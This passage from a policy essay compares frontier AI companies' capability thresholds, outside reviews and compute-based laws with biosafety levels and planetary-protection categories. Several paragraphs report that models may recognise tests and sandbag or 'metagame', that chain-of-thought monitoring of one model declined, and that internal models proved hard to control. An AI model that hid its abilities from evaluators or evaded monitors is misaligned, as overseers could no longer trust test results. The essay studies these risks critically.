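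That last figure also shows that testers can still write harder tests. Kinniment and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built new tasks as the old ones became too easy. Researchers can also give models problems that nobody has solved. But long tasks are expensive to write and to try out on people, and an unsolved problem has no answer key. A model's failure on such a problem would also show little, since human experts have failed on it too.

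Testing is also difficult because a model may recognise a test. It could then behave well only because it expects scrutiny, or *sandbag* (deliberately perform below its ability). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may notice tests more often than the company believes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) examines the same problem under the name "metagaming".

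In its defence, Anthropic argues that its conclusion does not depend on any single test, that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that its experience with earlier models is reassuring, and that monitoring would probably catch harmful behaviour inside the company. These arguments are weaker because monitoring faces a similar problem. OpenAI's monitors for Astra read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before acting, where a model may reveal that it has noticed a test. But InfoQ reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in its ability to monitor Astra this way.

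### Who checks the grades

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They have the best access to the evidence, but they work for a company that earns money by releasing models. METR's reviews of two of Anthropic's risk reports, and its own assessment of the company, show what outside scrutiny can add.

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR responded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

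In August Anthropic reported that AI had accelerated its progress "by less than a factor of 2", which would put it below the threshold. METR saw the private version and, as Zinner recounts, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. In an example from Anthropic's policy, normal progress is a ninefold increase in effective scale each year, so doubling the pace means an 81-fold increase. A factor of 1.97 means about 76-fold. Any such estimate is probably uncertain by more than the difference between 1.97 and 2.

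In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR received extensive access to private data from Anthropic. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

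These reviews count in Anthropic's favour to some extent, since it let an outsider see its data and publicly disagree. Its policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company. But reviewers can only publish criticism, not stop a release, and reading a report every few months does not replace routine checks. According to the August commentary, Anthropic had just disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, a central part of the ASL-3 protections.

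Anthropic has since begun working with outside evaluators embedded in the company, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In that essay Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also proposed making such evaluators a legal requirement for AI developers. Anthropic intends to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, according to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They could see problems as they arise and would depend less on what the company chooses to report.

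### Moving the thresholds

Anthropic has repeatedly redefined its AI research threshold as its models approached it. In March 2025 it split the threshold into a lower one for automating entry-level research and a higher one for dramatically accelerating progress. On 10 February 2026 it announced that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached the entry-level threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy dropped that threshold. Anthropic clarified the definition of the remaining one in April and revised the threshold for novel weapons in May.

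There is a good case for some of the changes, although their timing looks suspicious. The April revision removed an ambiguity, because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress. The new policy also requires regular reports on misalignment whether or not a model can do entry-level research. In November, Anthropic declared the redefined threshold met, which it would have had little reason to do if it had changed the threshold only to avoid meeting it.

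The loss of the entry-level threshold is harder to defend. The remaining threshold requires either replacing the company's whole research staff or doubling progress, and it gives little warning before either happens. Anthropic writes in its current policy that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with lighter safeguards. The old threshold was earlier, although Anthropic's difficulty with Opus 4.6 shows that it was not easy to measure.

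### Models that stay inside the company

Most controls on misuse take effect when a model is released to the public. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Staff had found these models hard to contain or control in tests, and some were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only.

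Anthropic soon published data that confirmed part of this. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes the company's charts of 4 December, which include three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. On 30 November, Amodei had announced that Anthropic was pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

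Keeping a model inside the company makes it harder for criminals to use, but does little to prevent sabotage or runaway research. Anthropic's policy identifies large AI companies as the most likely place for sabotage in the near term, because models there could influence the training of their successors and the evidence about their safety. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

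The frameworks have begun to cover internal use. But Anthropic's 30-day deadline runs only from when the company decides that a model poses significantly greater risks, so staff could already have been using the model for some time. Outside scrutiny of internal use is also new. METR ran a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published it as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

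### Counting operations instead

Laws need a trigger that does not depend on a company's judgement of its own model, and legislators have mostly chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. According to GovAI, the company frameworks influenced all three laws. OpenAI has published a separate framework (2026) explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

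A compute threshold is practical because a developer can calculate training compute before training begins. Capability tests need a model to test, and that model could deliberately underperform. The threshold also exempts small developers, who could not afford to train near that scale.

It works only if compute is a good guide to capability, and Anthropic's disclosures in December weaken that assumption. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high.

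A law that applies only above 10<sup>26</sup> operations therefore misses some of the most capable models in the world. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that this had already happened and that, because of the threshold, the rules did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) also reports him saying that Anthropic called 10<sup>26</sup> a starting point when it supported the Californian law, but has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> since June 2026.

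McCandlish expects the lower line to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. So the recommendation does not look self-serving, though he cannot see competitors' figures and outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's.

Lowering the threshold only delays the problem. Anthropic's policy gives an illustration in which algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> next year and 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> the year after. A threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would stop covering models of that ability after little more than two years. The European law partly addresses this by also letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities justify it.

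Compute is still useful as a first filter. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company with little compute is unlikely to lead the field. But a threshold based on a single training run leaves out the experiments that produce better algorithms. McCandlish wants regulators to consider the size of a training run, what models can do, and how fast AI is accelerating research.

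OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed another measure, *pretraining loss*, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss generally means a more capable model. Each company would agree to stop at a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. Unlike a count of operations, the loss reflects improvements in algorithms. But developers measure it before *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in the abilities that the companies' thresholds are meant to detect.

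## The three tier systems compared

Anthropic took the idea of AI safety levels from biosafety, so most published comparisons of AI rules with older tier systems focus on laboratory biosafety. Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of COSPAR's categories with AI safety levels, although a few authors have compared parts of the three schemes.

### What others have compared

Some researchers treated biosafety as a model for AI before AI safety levels existed. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) looked at how other fields keep research from causing harm and listed features of biosafety that machine-learning researchers could learn from, including training, laboratory safety officers, safety levels and the organisations that define them. It also warned that a field can apply such rules inconsistently or get no net benefit from them.

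*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) called on developers and policymakers to agree on AI safety levels, or an equivalent, and on what developers must do at each one. A forum post, *Biosafety Regulations (BMBL) and their relevance for AI*, favours levels because they would spare low-risk systems from heavy controls. It also suggests that experts could write short assessments of particular AI models, similar to the US biosafety manual's agent summary statements on particular microbes.

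*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) is more critical. It points out that biosafety levels stop at four, while Anthropic's first policy left the top of its scale open. An open-ended scale can give the impression that safeguards will always keep up with abilities, and it lets a company postpone hard decisions to levels that nobody has defined. Anthropic has since dropped the scale, which removes the undefined levels. The concern remains, however, because the company now considers a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid".

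*Biorisk is an unhelpful analogy for AI risk*, another forum post, argues that the differences between the two risks are more compelling than the similarities. Microbes attack bodies, which scientists understand fairly well, whereas AI could do harm through computer systems, infrastructure, the economy or politics. The post adds that there are established standards for reporting disease but none for reporting AI incidents. This is now partly out of date, since European law requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents. The point about the range of harms still holds and helps explain why companies set separate thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated research.

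A recent proposal also links planetary protection to biosafety. NASA's policy gives no method for assessing missions that deliberately carry living organisms, such as microbes that would make supplies on Mars. *A Framework for Evaluating Forward Contamination Risk for bio-ISRU Microorganisms* (Nattermann, 2026) proposes one that draws on research into biological containment. Scientists would expose an organism to one stress at a time, such as dryness or a lack of carbon, and test whether it could keep growing. They would aim to show that, even after a worst-case release, the chance of sustained growth on the Martian surface is at most 1 in 10,000. Two engineered microbes qualified as low-risk, even in large numbers. This approach assesses a known organism by what it can do, much as a risk group does, instead of counting spores of unknown species.

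Space law occasionally appears in lists of precedents for AI. The Bennett School at Cambridge (2020) described a project to draw lessons from the UN space treaty, embryo research regulation and other cases. RAND examined nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, but not space. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (2011) cited planetary protection as a precedent for dealing with a different hazard that nobody can rule out, arguing for international consultation before anyone sends messages to extraterrestrials.

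### The schemes side by side

None of these works sets out all three schemes together, as the table does.

| Question | Planetary protection | Biosafety | AI safety levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it classify? | A target body combined with a type of mission | A microbe by risk group, and work with it by biosafety level | What a model can do |
| What harm does it guard against? | Categories I to IV: spoiled evidence about life and its origins. Category V: harm to Earth's biosphere | Infection of staff and the public | Catastrophic misuse, sabotage by AI, and AI research that outruns human control |
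| Who classifies? | The agency that flies the mission, guided by COSPAR's list of bodies | The laboratory and its safety committee, guided by government lists | The company that built the model |
| How does it treat doubt? | Restricts a sample if every one of the six answers is "no" or "uncertain" | Sets a provisional level, mostly from known relatives | Inconsistently: doubt triggered stronger safeguards in May 2025 but not in February 2026 |
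| How does anyone check compliance? | Agency reviews, spore counts and voluntary reports to COSPAR | Inspections, funding conditions and accident reports | Company reports and some outside reviews |
| How does a tier change? | COSPAR revises its policy, or a mission team makes a case | Authorities revise their lists, or a committee reassesses the procedure | The company retests the model or rewrites the threshold |
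| What if the class proves wrong midway? | The team should abandon the sample if it cannot assure a safe return | The laboratory moves the work to stricter containment and monitors anyone exposed | The company adds safeguards, restricts access or pauses |

In each scheme, the people who want to do the work help to classify it, but the schemes differ in how much outsiders decide in advance. A NASA team planning a Europa lander cannot decide that Europa is uninteresting, because COSPAR has already listed it. Nor can a laboratory treat Marburg virus as a Group 2 microbe. An AI company, by contrast, writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and judges the results.

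Kasirzadeh therefore called for ways to hold developers responsible when they put a model in too low a tier. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), at least 200 employees see the full text of each risk report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its safety judgements were right. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

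In planetary protection, governments can build on a standard that mission teams did not write. The UK Space Agency's *UK Launches Planetary Protection Technical Framework* (2025) announced national guidance prepared with academics, industry and the Civil Aviation Authority, which licenses British spaceflight. An AI regulator would need a comparable standard from outside the AI companies before it could do the same.

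### Are planetary categories "hazard-tiered"?

Biosafety levels and AI thresholds are hazard-tiered, meaning that stricter tiers deal with greater danger, but only a small part of COSPAR's system works this way. Its Categories I to IV become stricter the more scientists could lose and the more likely a mission is to cause that loss. A Europa lander, for example, is in Category IV, the strictest outbound category, although it endangers nobody on Earth.

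One argument for using the label anyway is that COSPAR calls categorisation a "risk-informed decision-making process", and lost knowledge is a kind of harm. *Why planetary and exoplanetary protection differ* (2019) goes further, arguing that human benefit was the core reason for preventing both forward and backward contamination. On that view, ruining a search for life on Europa harms people because it prevents them from learning whether life exists there.

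That is a reasonable use of "harm", but "sensitivity" is a better word for what Categories I to IV measure, because "harm" obscures who bears the risk. If a lander contaminates Europa, this mainly hurts scientists and others who care about what could be learned there. Their own community writes the rules and can weigh that loss against what the lander would discover. If a Martian sample damaged crops, the people harmed would include some who had no part in the mission and gained nothing from it. The same is true of an escaped virus or an attack planned with an AI model.

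In structure, though, the outbound categories resemble biosafety levels more closely than the return categories do. COSPAR assigns them by target body and mission type, just as a laboratory chooses a biosafety level by microbe and procedure. An orbiter and a lander at Mars face different controls for much the same reason that a swab and a culture of the MERS virus do, which is that one activity gives contamination a much better chance to spread.

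Planetary protection sorts missions by danger to Earth only within Category V, which has two classes. Biosafety has four levels, and laboratories add intermediate ones such as "BSL-2+". OpenAI has two named tiers, High and Critical, with ordinary models below them. Anthropic began with ordered levels but decided in 2025 that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

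Because Earth return is classed as either restricted or unrestricted, much depends on that one decision, as it did for Japan's Phobos mission. Russia's plan for Phobos-Grunt fell between the two classes, combining an unrestricted return with strict containment. A middle class like this could be useful when the risk is very low but hard to calculate.

The argument against a middle class is that nobody would know which controls to leave out. BSL-2 works because biologists know how its microbes spread and how to treat the infections. They would not know either of these things about an organism from Enceladus. A two-way split is crude, but it does not require anyone to estimate how dangerous an unknown organism would be.

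### Three ways to handle ignorance

All three schemes call for caution when the risk is uncertain, but they differ in what it takes to relax the precautions. Such uncertainty arises when a panel answers "uncertain" to all six questions about an asteroid, when a hospital isolates a virus that nobody can identify, or when an AI company cannot rule out that its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

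COSPAR's rule is the clearest of the three. If all six answers are uncertain, the return is restricted, and nobody has to show that the asteroid has life. But suppose better data lead the panel to put the chance that radiation has sterilised the asteroid at 80%. The standard for that question is the "preponderance" of the evidence, which in its usual legal sense means more likely than not. The panel could therefore answer "yes" and release the sample while the other five answers were still "uncertain".

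The National Research Council wanted more convincing evidence than that, but COSPAR's policy does not include the Council's standard. A sample can therefore pass under the rule because scientists are fairly confident about one thing, even if they are ignorant of the rest.

The British rule of choosing the higher of two possible groups is cautious for the unidentified virus when staff recognise their uncertainty. It helps less if the virus looks like a harmless relative and they feel sure it belongs in Group 2. A laboratory that relied only on the current US list would initially place a dangerous new coronavirus in Group 2.

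Suppose experts at Anthropic think there is a 20% chance that the AI model has the dangerous ability. In 2025, that would probably have been enough for stronger safeguards, just as doubt was enough for Claude Opus 4. It would not be enough if Anthropic had to conclude that the model *had* the ability, which is closer to the standard it applied to Claude Opus 4.6.

The current research threshold also requires a positive finding, since Anthropic considers it met "if we determine" that one of its two conditions holds. METR found it plausible that the July models crossed the threshold. That would have been enough under a rule triggered by doubt, but under the actual wording it counted only as a disagreement.

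A default can also be too strict. If every unanswered question about a model triggered the highest safeguards, testers could never finish, because they can always think of another ability to check. COSPAR avoids this problem for icy worlds by letting teams show by calculation that their mission doesn't need the default safeguards. It also has no strict default for most small bodies, where it considers outbound contamination controls unwarranted "except on a case-by-case basis".

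### Comparing a risk with what would happen anyway

Planetary protection and AI rules also share the method of asking how much a new activity adds to an existing risk. The sixth question about samples is whether nature already delivers equivalent material to Earth, and the answer largely settled the Phobos case.

OpenAI asks a similar question about biological and chemical weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's definition of High capability, which is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with basic technical training. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. If companies instead compared each new model with the latest competing one, each could show that its own model added little, even as the total danger grew.

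Anthropic allows itself to justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create. If this argument plays a major role, Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. It must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors.

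Comparing added risk with existing risk is safer for Phobos than for AI, because JAXA's sample does not change how often meteorites fall to Earth. AI companies, however, respond to each other, so one company can use another's release to justify its own.

### What evidence each scheme has

Kasirzadeh uses two terms from statistics to judge AI safety levels. A measurement is *valid* if it reflects what matters, and *reliable* if different people using it get the same result. Developers cannot observe catastrophic risk directly, so they have to infer it from tests of a model's abilities.

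The other schemes also differ in reliability and validity. A spore count is fairly reliable because another technician can repeat it, but its validity is limited because most microbes do not form colonies in the test. Biosafety levels are more valid because they are based on known diseases, although committees sometimes disagree about the same virus. AI assessments are weak on both counts. The tests may miss an ability, and METR and Anthropic could examine much the same private data and still disagree about whether a threshold crossing was plausible.

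Of the three systems, only biosafety has a long record of accidents. The record is incomplete, but it includes hundreds of infections and some information about their causes. If procedural errors cause most incidents, laboratories can improve training and see whether the number of incidents falls.

Planetary protection has nothing like this, because nobody knows of a harmful extraterrestrial sample. Five missions have returned samples from beyond the Moon, all without harm. That record alone is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a harm rate as high as 45% per mission. It would take about 3 million harmless returns to show, at the same confidence level, that the rate was below one in a million. The case for releasing those samples therefore depends almost entirely on biology and physics.

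AI developers can run a test thousands of times on the same model, which nobody can do with a returning capsule, but the results soon become outdated. On 5 November 2026, METR published its review of the models Anthropic had on 15 July, almost four months earlier. Within days, Anthropic issued a system card for a newer model. Repeating a test also does not help if the test measures the wrong thing or if the model detects that it is being tested.

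According to Zinner, Anthropic told US regulators on 2 November that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards.

### What AI developers could borrow

The most useful idea in planetary protection may be to classify an activity before starting it, as NASA does with missions that are still concepts. An AI company could do the same for a large training run by stating which thresholds the model might reach and putting the matching security in place before training, instead of waiting for tests of the finished model. Anthropic's research threshold already allows the company to act on expected progress.

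A company could also adopt strict defaults, assuming that any model more capable than its predecessors had crossed the next threshold until tests showed otherwise, much as COSPAR does with icy worlds. Kasirzadeh recommends something similar for higher AI safety levels while testing remains weak. Developers would bear the burden of proof, allow wider safety margins, test for longer and release models in stages. This would delay the release of some harmless models, but only temporarily if the company also published what evidence would lift the default.

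COSPAR also says in advance when a team should abandon a sample, however much the mission cost. Such a rule is most useful when people have spent years on a project and have a strong motive to think the danger is small.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had a similar rule, under which Anthropic promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The current version commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

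The pause that Eadicicco reported shows that a company can hold back releases without an external rule, but no outside body can make Anthropic continue the pause.

An AI company can withdraw or restrict a model that runs on its own computers, while a mission team cannot call back a capsule after it enters the atmosphere. The company loses this advantage if someone steals the weights or it publishes them. It also has to notice the problem before it can act. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic retroactively revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after it discovered the eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The revised rating was still no higher than "low".

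### Why the borrowing might fail

Planetary protection has operated under unusually easy conditions. There have been few missions, a handful of agencies have flown most of them, and each takes years to prepare. A panel can spend a year studying one moon because it will not change in that time. COSPAR issued three editions of its policy between 2021 and 2026, while Anthropic issued five versions of its own policy between February and July 2026.

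Some of Anthropic's revisions settled basic questions about what its threshold meant. In July it decided that the research threshold would not count as crossed if AI only offset a slowdown from other causes, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". COSPAR also changes its limits, but −28 °C has a clear meaning whoever measures it. A default works much less well if developers cannot say what they would have to disprove.

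AI also has more participants. At least 12 companies have published safety frameworks, but others develop models without one, and a tier system does little about people who never apply it. Biosafety already has this problem on a smaller scale. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* warns that AI may increase the number of hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories working with dangerous materials outside standard protocols.

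Commercial pressure is probably the most serious difference. Until recently, planetary protection cost agencies a few per cent of a mission's budget and companies almost nothing, because companies were not flying to Mars. An agency that gave up a sample would lose the science and some prestige, whereas an AI company that gave up a model might lose customers, investors and its influence over the field. A less careful competitor could then release something similar within months. Anthropic gives this as its reason for no longer promising to meet its strictest safety recommendations on its own.

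Planetary protection is starting to face such pressure. When private and crewed missions began to look realistic, NASA reconsidered several of its rules within a few years. That could mean the old rules were excessive, or that they had lasted because few people had much to gain from breaking them. China's plan to bring back Martian samples by about 2031 will test the duty to abandon a sample under conditions closer to those in AI, since a team that gave up its sample could lose the chance to be first.

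These objections are stronger against some proposals than others. Early classification and strict defaults can work inside a single company if it defines its thresholds clearly and can tolerate some delay. A duty to abandon is harder for one company to sustain, because complying would put it at a disadvantage to its competitors. That duty would need a law or an agreement that bound all the leading developers. COSPAR's policy is voluntary, so it does not bind even space agencies in this way.
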